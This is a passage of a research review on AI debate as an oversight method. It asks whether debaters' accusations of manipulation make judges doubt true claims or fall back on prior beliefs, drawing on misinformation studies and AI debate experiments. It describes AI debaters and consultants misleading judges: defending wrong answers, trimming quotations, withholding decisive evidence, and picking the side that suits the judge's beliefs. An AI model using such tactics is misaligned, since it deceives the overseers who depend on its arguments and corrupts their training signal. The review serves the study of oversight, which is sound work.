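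| Message | US: false statements | US: true statements | Poland: false statements | Poland: true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check emphasising who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check emphasising the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Coverage of misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
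| Coverage of misinformation, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, no message had a significant effect, although the estimates pointed in similar directions. Hoes and colleagues suggest this may be because the participants were younger or because political opinion there is unusually settled.

The tips for spotting bias had the worst results. In both the United States and Poland, they lowered belief in true statements without significantly lowering belief in false ones. A debater who tells the judge to watch for the opponent's slant without pointing to an example gives similar advice.

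Fact-checks lowered belief in false statements much more. In the United States, both versions of the fact-checks improved discernment, which Hoes and colleagues measured as the gap between ratings of true and false statements. No other message clearly improved discernment in either country, and in Poland the coverage without context made it worse.

Even fact-checks sometimes lowered belief in true statements, unlike the tags that Clayton and colleagues tested. But one version did so significantly only in the United States, and the other only in Poland. Hoes and colleagues also found almost no significant differences between the paired versions. Participants rated only five statements, so these patterns may depend heavily on which statements the researchers chose.

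Hoes and colleagues argue that a small loss of belief in true information can outweigh a larger gain in rejecting falsehoods, because people meet far more reliable news than misinformation. The same may be true of debates, since even a debater defending a wrong answer can use mostly true statements, selected and arranged to mislead. A judge who doubts everything a little more will then reject many true statements for each false one.

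In a second survey a week later, the American participants were no longer better at rejecting falsehoods or more doubtful about true statements.

### False warnings about accurate reports

The general warnings in these experiments were fair, since misinformation does exist, and the tagged headlines were false. A debater's accusation, however, may be false. Memory research offers closer evidence because psychologists have studied the effects of warning people about accurate accounts.

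Much of this research concerns eyewitnesses. In a typical experiment, people see an event, read or hear someone else's account of it, and then answer questions about what they saw. Clayton and colleagues note that people warned about errors in the account can overcorrect and identify fewer true details than people who were not warned. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. In a related experiment published in 2002, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger warned participants that a fellow witness was unreliable, and the participants then recalled fewer of the details that the witness had reported correctly.

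In April 2017, a team of political scientists tested the effect with political news. They showed 434 American adults a four-minute video in which three members of Congress gave speeches on health care, a United Nations resolution and the New York subway. After some unrelated questions, each person read one of three versions of a news article about the speeches. The first gave no details. The second accurately repeated 20 facts from the video. The third repeated nine of those facts accurately and altered the other 11.

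Half the participants then read a warning that "some of the information presented in the news article you read was inaccurate". This was untrue for those who had read the accurate article. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test on the 20 facts, with instructions to answer from the video. The table gives the approximate share of questions they answered correctly.

| Article | Facts tested | No warning | Warning |
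|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The nine that were accurate in both detailed versions | 76% | 68% |
| Accurate | The 11 that the third version altered | 75% | 70% |
| Partly false | The nine accurate facts | 72% | 68% |
| Partly false | The 11 altered facts | 46% | 52% |

Readers of the vague article scored 59% without a warning, so reading an accurate article raised scores by 16 or 17 percentage points. The false warning removed between a third and a half of that benefit. Readers who received it still did better than people who had read no details, so they trusted the article less but did not ignore it.

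Readers of the accurate article also became less sure of themselves. They chose "none of the answers are correct" for about 7% of questions without a warning and about 15% with the false warning. Some rejected the right answer when it was listed, even though they had seen it in the video and read it in the article.

The evidence is not strong. The fall was statistically significant for one group of nine facts and for all 20 together, but not for the other 11. The warning had a negligible effect on readers of the vague article, and its effect on readers of the accurate article was not significantly different. The researchers excluded 115 people who had not properly seen the material, and those people differed from the rest in age, sex and political knowledge.

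The warning helped only partly when it was true. Readers of the partly false article chose the false details for 25% of the altered facts with the warning, compared with 33% without it. Their correct answers rose by six points, which fell just short of statistical significance. Similarly, a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, covering 25 studies, found that warning people after they had read misinformation removed about half of its effect on memory.

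Participants also rated the credibility of the video and the article. The warning lowered the article's rating whether or not the article contained errors, and the vague version lowered it by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The warning did not affect the video's rating. People therefore distrusted only the source that the warning named, including the parts of it that were true.

This experiment resembles a false accusation in a debate more closely than the others do. Participants received the warning after they had read the material, and it concerned one source and did not identify any passage they could check. Bob could use almost the same words about Alice. But the warning came from the researchers, who had no apparent reason to discredit the article, and nobody defended it. Participants had also watched the original events on video. A debate judge who has only Alice's word for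 a claim has no such memory to rely on, so an accusation might reduce the judge's belief more.

### Training people to recognise manipulation

Researchers can teach people how manipulation works instead of issuing a warning. In this approach, called inoculation, they show people weakened examples of misleading techniques in advance, hoping they will resist the real thing. Designers of AI debates might train judges to recognise manipulation in this way, and a debater who keeps naming the opponent's rhetorical tricks gives the judge a biased version of the same training.

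The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. Players learn six common misinformation techniques in a simulated social network. Early evaluations mostly measured how players rated false items and included few true ones. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, used a balanced test in which 421 American players labelled the same four real and four fake headlines before and after the game.

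After the game, players correctly identified an average of 0.28 more of the four fake headlines but 0.17 fewer of the four real ones. Their total score out of eight rose by 0.11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Distrust, measured separately as a general tendency to call headlines fake, also rose, although Maertens and colleagues had predicted it would fall.

Players became seven percentage points better at identifying fake headlines and about four points worse at identifying real ones. These changes slightly raise overall accuracy if half of all headlines are fake, but lower it by about two points if only one in five is.

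The study had no control group that skipped the game, so something other than the game may have caused part of the change. Repetition is unlikely to explain the greater distrust, because *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) reports that people tend to find repeated claims more believable. The players had also chosen to play, and they scored well above the American average before they started, which left less room to improve.

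In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection theory to reanalyse earlier experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game. They found that players had become more inclined to label any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false. If they are right, earlier researchers mistook a change in response bias for an improvement in skill.

Meta-analyses of inoculation are more favourable. A recent one by Almog Simchon and colleagues, which also used signal detection theory, found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more inclined to disbelieve news in general. The findings may differ because the meta-analysis covered a broader set of interventions than the two games. An intervention can also increase both distrust and discernment. Maertens and colleagues mention a media literacy intervention, tested by Andrew Guess and colleagues,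 that made people more distrustful in general but better at telling true news from false.

People can therefore learn about manipulation without coming to reject true information. But a balanced course on misleading techniques is more likely to achieve this than an opponent's accusations, which aren't designed to teach the judge when to trust.

### Accusers with something to gain

A politician may benefit when a reader doubts a true report, while fact-checkers and experimenters do not. Pfänder and Altay describe how populist leaders have used the term "fake news" to discredit good journalism. These charges resemble a debater's accusations more closely than warning labels do, because the accuser wants the audience to disbelieve the accused.

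The evidence on accusations from people with interests of their own is thinner. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* cites a 2019 experiment by Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier, in which people who were shown public figures' statements about fake news then trusted the media less and identified real news less accurately. Knowing that public figures have their own interests was evidently not enough to prevent the effect. But public figures complain about fake news for many reasons, and people may not see them as rivals of the press the way a judge sees Bob as Alice's rival.

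The 2023 experiment also included something close to a direct accusation of manipulation. For half the participants, the false article was about climate change, and for the other half, it claimed that a powerful elite controls the news media and uses them to manipulate the public. Participants then rated true headlines based on stories from mainstream outlets, which the headlines did not name.

Reading a false article made true headlines less credible to participants, but the researchers report that the climate article seemed to account for most of the effect. The accusation against the media apparently had less effect, which is surprising if accusations of manipulation are especially likely to make people suspicious. Many participants may have heard the accusation too often to be affected by it, as the cry-wolf view would predict, or they may not have connected it with headlines that named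 no source.

The fact-check shown to participants who had read the accusation against the media said there was no proof of it. Across both topics, people who saw a fact-check rated true headlines about as credible as the control group did. A prompt refutation may therefore undo most of the damage from a false accusation. But the fact-checker appeared neutral, whereas in a debate the refutation would come from Alice, whom Bob has just called a manipulator.

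### How much people doubt before any warning

Whether more doubt makes a judge less accurate depends on how doubtful the judge already was. Pfänder and Altay measured existing doubt in their meta-analysis, using only participants who had received no warning or other intervention. They compared how far ratings of true news fell short of full belief with how far ratings of false news fell short of full disbelief. For example, if people believe 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, the errors are 50 and 20 points, so people lean towards disbelief by 30 points.

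The average lean towards disbelief was 0.32 standard deviations, while the difference between ratings of true and false news was 1.12. Among the 42,074 participants for whom Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings, about 59% leaned towards disbelief. This suggests that a general warning often pushes people further towards an error they already make. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from making them reject more false news.

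But the lean depends on which false claims researchers use. Most of the studies took false headlines from fact-checking websites. In three studies, researchers instead collected new headlines automatically from media outlets, and participants and fact-checkers rated them soon after publication. People in these three studies were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief, probably because fact-checkers often select claims that look doubtful.

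A debater trained to win has good reason to avoid claims that look doubtful. If the false claims in a debate are plausible, the judge may start out too trusting, and some extra doubt could help. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a judge with a d′ of 1 is too trusting, with c at −0.5. They believe 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and are right 67% of the time. If an accusation moves c to 0, they believe 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, and accuracy rises to 69%. A second accusation with the same effect moves c to 0.5. The judge then believes 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones, and accuracy returns to 67%.

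The judge's discernment never changes in this example. The first accusation improves accuracy by correcting a bias, and the second reduces accuracy by creating the opposite bias. An experiment that only measured belief in true claims would make both accusations look harmful.

Such measures also assume that every claim is either true or false, whereas much manipulation consists of true statements that mislead. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a newspaper headline reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it implied that the vaccine had caused the death, and there was no evidence of that at the time. Alice's shortened quotation about the bus lane is similar, because the report did contain those words. If Bob's accusation makes a judge doubt the quotation more, the judge trusts a "true" statement less but understands the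 matter better. To measure the damage that accusations do, experimenters would need to use claims that are neither false nor misleading.

### From news readers to debate judges

The false warning about the news article harmed the article's credibility but not the video's. If judges react the same way, Bob's accusation will mainly lower belief in what Alice says, and hers in what he says. After both accusations, the judge may seem to distrust everything, although each accusation affected only one speaker. Equal distrust of both sides may or may not change the verdict.

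Distrust of a debater also cannot affect every part of a debate equally. However dishonest the debater seems, a judge has no reason to doubt the wording of verified quotations, such as those in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The judge would instead doubt the debater's summaries, inferences and assurances that nothing important was missing. The more a case rests on verified material, the less an unsupported accusation should damage it, although a debater can still allege that a genuine quotation is out of context.

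Judges may also start out less trusting than readers of news, because they know that one of the debaters may be defending a falsehood. If warnings work by ending a presumption of honesty, they should have less effect on someone who never presumed honesty in the first place. The effect may therefore be weaker in debates than in the experiments on news. However, repetition could make it stronger, since debaters can repeat an accusation in every speech, whereas participants in the experiments usually saw a general warning only once.

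The American effects disappeared within a week, which suggests that human judges may not carry their distrust into another debate several days later. This would help little within a single debate, because the judge gives a verdict soon after the accusation. None of these experiments tested AI judges, which may react differently.

The effects on true information were mostly small, and few judges would change a confident verdict because of them. They would matter mainly in close debates, but even a slight advantage there could teach debaters during training to make false accusations habitually.

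## The view that judges fall back on what they already believed

A judge who distrusts both Alice and Bob still has to decide whether the bus lane shortened journeys. If their accusations cancel out and the judge can't check their arguments, the judge may choose whichever answer seemed right before either of them spoke. The debate then has no effect on the verdict, however good the arguments were.

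Experiments on debate give this view only partial support. People who began with a wrong answer changed their minds more often than people who began with a right one, but most still kept the wrong answer. Some AI judges instructed to hold a false belief held it more strongly after a debate.

### When falling back is reasonable

When debaters make general accusations of manipulation against each other, the judge should keep the opinion they formed from the rest of the debate, rather than return to the one they held before it began. Suppose the judge first gave the bus lane a 30% chance of having shortened journeys, and Alice's figures raised that to 60%. If Alice and Bob then call each other manipulative, the judge should stay at 60%. To return to 30%, the judge must also treat Alice's figures as worthless. The view that judges fall back on what they already believed therefore requires the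 accusations to discredit the arguments too, which would be an extreme form of blanket distrust.

Judges are sometimes right to fall back on what they already believed. A transport planner who has seen the results of fifty similar bus lanes may do better to rely on that record than on two persuasive debaters whose figures nobody can check. Falling back can also protect a judge from being talked into something dangerous. Someone who would normally refuse to switch off a safety system should keep refusing if the only case for doing so comes from debaters they have good reason to distrust.

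In AI supervision, though, falling back on prior beliefs defeats the purpose of debate, which is to help judges with questions they can't answer well alone. Judges who always return to their first answer are as accurate as they would have been without a debate. If that answer is right on 40% of a set of hard questions, they reward the wrong debater 60% of the time, and training pushes the AI towards their mistakes.

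Debaters who can choose which answer to defend might learn to choose the one the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They gave each of four language models a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, then asked which side it wanted to argue. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge.

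### Opinions, attempts and surface cues

A judge who gives up on the arguments can fall back on an opinion about the topic, such as a dislike of bus lanes. These opinions can be strong even when the judge knows little about the particular case, and people with similar politics or backgrounds often share them.

The judge can also fall back on their own attempt at the problem, such as reading a program's code to decide whether it works. This is more useful than a general opinion because it draws on evidence about the case, but it depends on the judge's ability. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which appears to summarise the experiments by Elasky and colleagues on code and logic tasks, debate helped mostly by making judges stop accepting wrong answers, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. If accusations led a judge to disregard the critic, the judge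 would go back to accepting wrong answers.

Finally, the judge can rely on surface cues, such as which debater spoke first or wrote more. These cues are not beliefs about the question, and the judge may not notice their influence. Speaking order can have a large effect on AI judges. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns. That speaker also had an extra chance to rebut, so the preference may not have been purely superficial.

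Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that some other AI judges favoured whichever argument they read first. Both sides wrote at the same time, and each judge saw every debate in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, another small model, the figures were 68% and 27%. The order made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model.

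Researchers can separate these influences by asking judges for their general view of the topic, having them answer the question before the debate, and swapping the order of the arguments. For instance, if accusations make judges rely on surface cues, swapping the order should change more verdicts when debaters accuse each other than when they don't.

### News reports that leave disputes unresolved

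Journalists often quote two politicians who contradict each other without saying who is right. Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, tested how this affects readers' confidence that they can find the truth in factual political disputes, which researchers call epistemic political efficacy. Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find The Truth* (2011) reports that people were more likely to doubt they could find the truth after reading an article that only listed competing claims.

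This resembles the position of a judge who hears two debaters accuse each other and can check neither accusation. But Pingree's finding does not show that readers who give up on finding the truth return to an earlier opinion. They might instead pick a side at random or stop caring about the dispute.

Journalists can adjudicate a dispute, which means checking the competing claims and telling readers what the evidence shows, or they can only quote both sides. Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014) compared the two approaches in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking, and epistemic political efficacy*. Adjudication corrected readers' factual beliefs and led them to rate the news more highly. People can therefore move away from a mistaken belief when someone they trust settles the dispute.

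But adjudication made readers who were less interested in the issues less confident that they could find the truth, the opposite of what the 2011 result might suggest. According to a summary by the American Press Institute, these readers also found politics more complicated after reading an article that adjudicated than after reading one that did not. Perhaps they had not realised how much there was to check. The institute suggests also testing disputes in which the facts clearly favour one side.

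If the same holds for debates, a judge could learn that an accusation was accurate, correct their view of the bus lane, and still become less sure of their ability to judge such questions. Losing confidence and returning to a prior belief are separate outcomes, so an experiment on accusations would have to measure both.

### People who began with the wrong belief

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the most direct test of whether people keep their prior beliefs after a debate. It had 507 human participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each writing up to 100 words per round.

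Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic. One pair concerned whether anyone had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a more specific question, such as whether the United States in the 1970s had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights or had only funded research and given up. They answered the specific question again after either reading a debate on it or questioning a single AI consultant. Carro and colleagues kept the groups that began with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal in size.

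| Format | General belief at the start | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate produced a statistically significant gain overall (p = 0.028), but the gains within each group were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Consultancy produced no gain, although the consultancy judges had less room to improve because they started at about 51%.

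The percentages imply that 54 of the 92 debate judges first gave the wrong specific answer, and that 19 of those 54 (35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, only four (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the judges had just guessed again, both groups should have switched about equally often. After consultancy, 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

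Prior belief still mattered a lot. Before the debate, judges with the right general belief led the others by 42 percentage points. Debate narrowed the gap to 26 points, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 23 points before and 24 after.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Of these, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the debates changed people's opinion of the whole topic or only their answer to the question debated.

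Judges may have been less tempted to fall back on what they already believed here than in many real disputes. Because the topics were unfamiliar, they began with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100. Judges who began less confident gained about four percentage points more from debate than the rest. This would fit the idea that strong beliefs are harder to shift, but the difference was not significant. One debater also often had to deny something a judge might recognise once reminded of it. In the debate on supersonic flight, for example, the truthful side mentioned Concorde, which many people will have heard of.

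Judges' confidence in their answers rose to 68 after debate. This suggests that hearing two sides without a ruling does not necessarily leave people unsure what to believe. It does not contradict Pingree, who measured people's general confidence in their ability to find the truth. Judges' confidence in their answers rose even more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, although their accuracy did not improve.

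### Strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people hold stronger opinions. Their human judges were 4% to 10% more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

For the COVID-19 claims, the researchers recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream views and sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. After debate, the two groups were about equally accurate. The odds that a mainstream judge gave the right answer were 1.10 times a sceptic's after debate and 0.70 times after consultancy. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1, and the change between formats was not significant (p = 0.13).

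If judges had followed their general beliefs, one group should have been more accurate wherever those beliefs pointed to the right answer. The groups were similarly accurate after debate, which is evidence against the fallback view. This evidence is weak because some of the claims, such as one about whether men produce more antibodies than women, have no obvious connection with scepticism about vaccines.

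The comparison between formats has another weakness. All 68 judges took part in consultancies, but Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had practice from the consultancies. Some of debate's advantage may therefore have come from better judges.

Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

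### AI judges with an assigned belief

AI judges can often answer correctly before the debate starts. Five commercial models with no assigned belief answered Carro and colleagues' questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate. To also create judges with wrong beliefs, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the model's instructions. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

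| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 would have done better to keep its first answers, though its drop in accuracy just missed significance (p = 0.068). Falling back on one's own answer is a failure only if the debate would have led to a better one, which it often won't for a judge who already knows most of the answers.

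The judges with false beliefs fit the fallback view better. GPT-5.2 improved when its belief was true and got worse when it was false, as if it used the debate to find support for what it already believed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern, but its changes were small and not significant on their own. In consultancies, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from its assigned belief, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rising from 11% to 21% when it was false. A lone consultant seems to have swayed it toward whichever answer the consultant defended, whereas in a debate one of the two debaters always argued for the answer it already believed.

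This effect appeared without any accusations of manipulation. It was not universal, since debate corrected some of the false beliefs assigned to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges may also have simply been following their instructions, which were to respond from the assigned perspective and base their verdict only on that belief and the debate, although they could revise the belief for sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might find these instructions contradictory.

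Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates more accurately when they gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants (78.5%) than when it had no persona (69.8%). Their results may differ from those of Carro and colleagues because the beliefs that Carro and colleagues assigned usually implied an answer to the question under debate, while many of the participants' beliefs did not.

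### Panels of judges

If individual judges fall back on prior belief, a majority vote among several judges helps only if they are usually right or make different mistakes. When three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). That is 65% if p is 0.6, but only 35% if p is 0.4. A panel of judges who all return to first answers that are usually wrong is therefore less accurate than a single such judge.

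Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Both improvements were significant. In groups where most members began with the wrong general belief, accuracy under simple voting rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, so the majority was still usually wrong.

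In another condition, people judged a debate alone and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate but did not improve further with discussion. It was 62.2% afterward, while their average confidence went up from 66 to 71.

AI panels depended even more on the beliefs their members started with. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate, the panel was right 95.5% of the time if two of them had been assigned a true belief and 12.1% of the time if two had been assigned a false one. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate. Making three copies agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give way even when they were right.

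Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different demographic personas, so either kind of variety could explain the gain. If accusations do make judges fall back on prior belief, a mixed panel should limit the damage better than many copies of one model, as long as its members don't share a mistake.

### How the debaters attacked each other

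None of these results shows what happens when both debaters routinely make accusations of manipulation. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the main goal and asked them to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning, but did not tell them to question the opponent's honesty. In the opening round they published, which is about supersonic flight, one debater argues that Concorde's commercial service contradicts the other's claim, but neither accuses the other of trying to mislead the judge.

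Rahman and colleagues had two language models look for 11 persuasion strategies in the debates. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models detected in 67% of cases. The models found debaters pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%. This suggests that the debaters argued mainly about evidence, but the analysis could have missed accusations of dishonesty because none of the 11 categories covered them.

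In one published transcript, a debater comes closer to accusing its opponent. The debate was about whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19, a claim labelled false in the researchers' data. One debater defended the claim by citing studies that found higher levels in men. The opponent replied that men's antibodies decline faster, and the first debater complained that this shifted the focus from how many antibodies men produce to how long they last. The opponent countered that the first debater had overlooked what the claim implied.

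The judge first thought the claim was false, with a confidence of 53, and ended up thinking it was true, with a confidence of 78. Each side had accused the other of misreading the claim, but the judge did not dismiss both complaints or return to the first answer. When explaining the verdict, the judge agreed that the opponent had tried to shift the focus. The judge could check that complaint against the wording of the claim, and it seems fair, even though it led to the answer labelled wrong.

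A single transcript, chosen to illustrate a change of mind, can't show how judges usually react. The charge "my opponent is changing the subject" is also much milder and more specific than "my opponent is manipulating you". Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues varied how often debaters accused each other. People judging their debates could move away from wrong beliefs when the arguments gave them a reason to, so judges don't always fall back on what they already believed. But about two-thirds of the people who began with a wrong answer in the 2026 debates kept it without a barrage of accusations, and nobody has measured how much larger that share would be with one.

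## The view that accusations stay useful because they can be checked

Supporters of this view think that specific accusations can stay useful however often debaters make them, because the judge can check them without trusting the accuser. When Bob says that Alice cut her quotation short, for example, the judge can read the rest of the sentence.

Debate experiments support part of this view. Human judges asked for proof when debaters accused each other, and changed their minds when they got it. But the judges reached some wrong verdicts even after correctly catching a debater in a false statement. Some manipulation also gives judges nothing to look up.

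### Why a check does not depend on trust

Suppose that 30% of the quotations in debates are misleading, and that Bob accuses Alice of trimming every quotation she uses, so his accusations alone give the judge no evidence about which ones are misleading. After reading the full sentence that a quotation came from, the judge accepts 95% of true accusations and 5% of false ones. An accepted accusation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the probability that the quotation is misleading from 30% to 89%. If the judge rejects the accusation, the probability falls to 2%.

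These figures stay the same however often Bob accuses Alice. By comparison, a general accusation at the routine rates used earlier raised the probability of manipulation only from 30% to 31%. Bob's frequent accusations still take up the judge's time. If he challenges twenty quotations and the judge can check only three, the judge may miss the one that matters.

The accused can also answer a specific accusation with evidence. Alice can quote the rest of the sentence without having to persuade the judge that she is honest in general. If the rest turns out to be harmless, Bob looks careless or dishonest, and the judge may discount his other claims. A debater that loses this way during training should learn to make fewer false accusations, even if the designers add no formal penalty.

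### What an opponent adds

One of the consultancies run by Michael and colleagues shows how hard it can be to find a trimmed quotation without an opponent's help. The judge could not open the story, but each verified quotation came with numbers showing its position in the text. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to life on another planet. The consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers, when the right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

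The consultant quoted a line about the advantages of changeling bodies, and the judge kept asking for the words that came after it. The consultant eventually supplied them with a gap in the middle. The judge noticed the gap from the position numbers and insisted on the complete passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge's confidence in the right answer then rose from 60% to 90%, by which point the consultant had taken eight turns.

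An opponent who had read the story could have pointed to those words in the second round. Michael and colleagues describe the judge's success as unusual for a consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debates were significantly less likely to leave out decisive evidence. They were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

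### When opposed parties reveal the truth

Economists have studied when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who want to influence the decision, as in lobbying or a court case. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses the case where these people provide verifiable information. In models of this kind, they can withhold facts or be vague, but they cannot get away with a false statement.

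Suppose the bus lane shortened journeys by two minutes, and Alice, arguing alone, wants the judge to believe it saved as much time as possible. She can prove the exact figure or say only that the saving was "at least one minute". A sceptical judge assumes the smallest saving that fits her words, and so would believe one minute if she were vague and two if she proved the figure. Alice therefore proves the figure. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary in such cases, but only if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows enough about the subject and what the parties want.

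Now suppose that the judge is naive and takes vague statements at face value, but Bob is also there and wants the judge to believe the saving is as small as possible. If the true figure is two minutes, Bob gains by proving it when the judge's estimate is five, and Alice gains by proving it when the estimate is one. Whenever the judge is wrong, one of them has a reason to correct the mistake and the means to do so. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for the judge's lack of knowledge and sophistication.

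Competition alone is not generally enough. If the timing equipment was faulty and both debaters would look bad for relying on it, neither will mention it. Designers of AI debates deal with this partly by making the game zero-sum. The debaters must also know the relevant facts and have enough space to present them.

General accusations of manipulation do not meet the requirement that statements be verifiable. Bob can call Alice manipulative when she is not, and she has no document that proves her innocence. If she is manipulating the judge through her tone, Bob may be unable to prove it. So when the judge is mistaken about Alice, one of the debaters still wants to correct the mistake but may have no proof to offer.

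Vaccari (2023) considers two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests. If the advisers are fully deterred from misreporting, the decision maker can always choose correctly, but in many situations the information is not fully verifiable and they can misreport it. Both situations can arise in a single debate, since software can make it nearly impossible to invent a quotation while the debaters can still describe each other's motives however they like.

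Debaters must also be willing to look for problems. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) extended the model to parties who choose how much information to gather. They found that parties with completely opposed interests still reveal everything, as long as their payoffs are suitably nonlinear in the decision maker's beliefs. Suppose instead that Bob's payoff is linear because his reward is the probability the judge assigns to his answer. If he does not know what a search of the report would reveal, and would have to disclose the result, he has no reason to search, because he can expect the result to help him as much as it hurts him on average.

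### Specific and general warnings

In tests by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning reduced belief in true headlines, but tags on individual headlines did not. In an earlier memory experiment, a specific warning also worked better than a general one, although it was specific in a different sense.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, gave 125 psychology students a fictional account of a minibus accident, told in 14 short messages. The fourth message said the passengers were elderly, and for four of the five groups, the eleventh message corrected this. The students then answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out of the bus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being elderly, out of a maximum of 20.

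| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| Correction, after a general warning | 3.36 |
| Correction, after a specific warning | 2.12 |
| Correction that also said who the passengers really were | 2.22 |

The general warning said that the media sometimes fail to check facts. The specific warning explained that people often keep relying on information after a correction, as with the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or jurors who use evidence they have been told to disregard. The specific warning cut references to elderly passengers by almost half compared with the correction alone. The general warning cut them by 17%, which was not statistically significant.

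Neither warning made students remember fewer of the story's other facts or write shorter answers, which is some evidence that warnings don't inevitably make people doubt everything. The general warning also did better among students who remembered the correction, significantly reducing their references to elderly passengers. Its effect in that group did not differ significantly from those of the two more successful methods.

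The specific warning described a mental error but didn't identify any misleading passage in the story. It also told students not to rely on outdated information, while the general warning only asked them to read and answer carefully. Both warnings came before the story, whereas a debater usually makes an accusation after the judge has read the misleading claim. The experiment is therefore more direct support for explaining to judges in advance how they might be misled than for making specific accusations.

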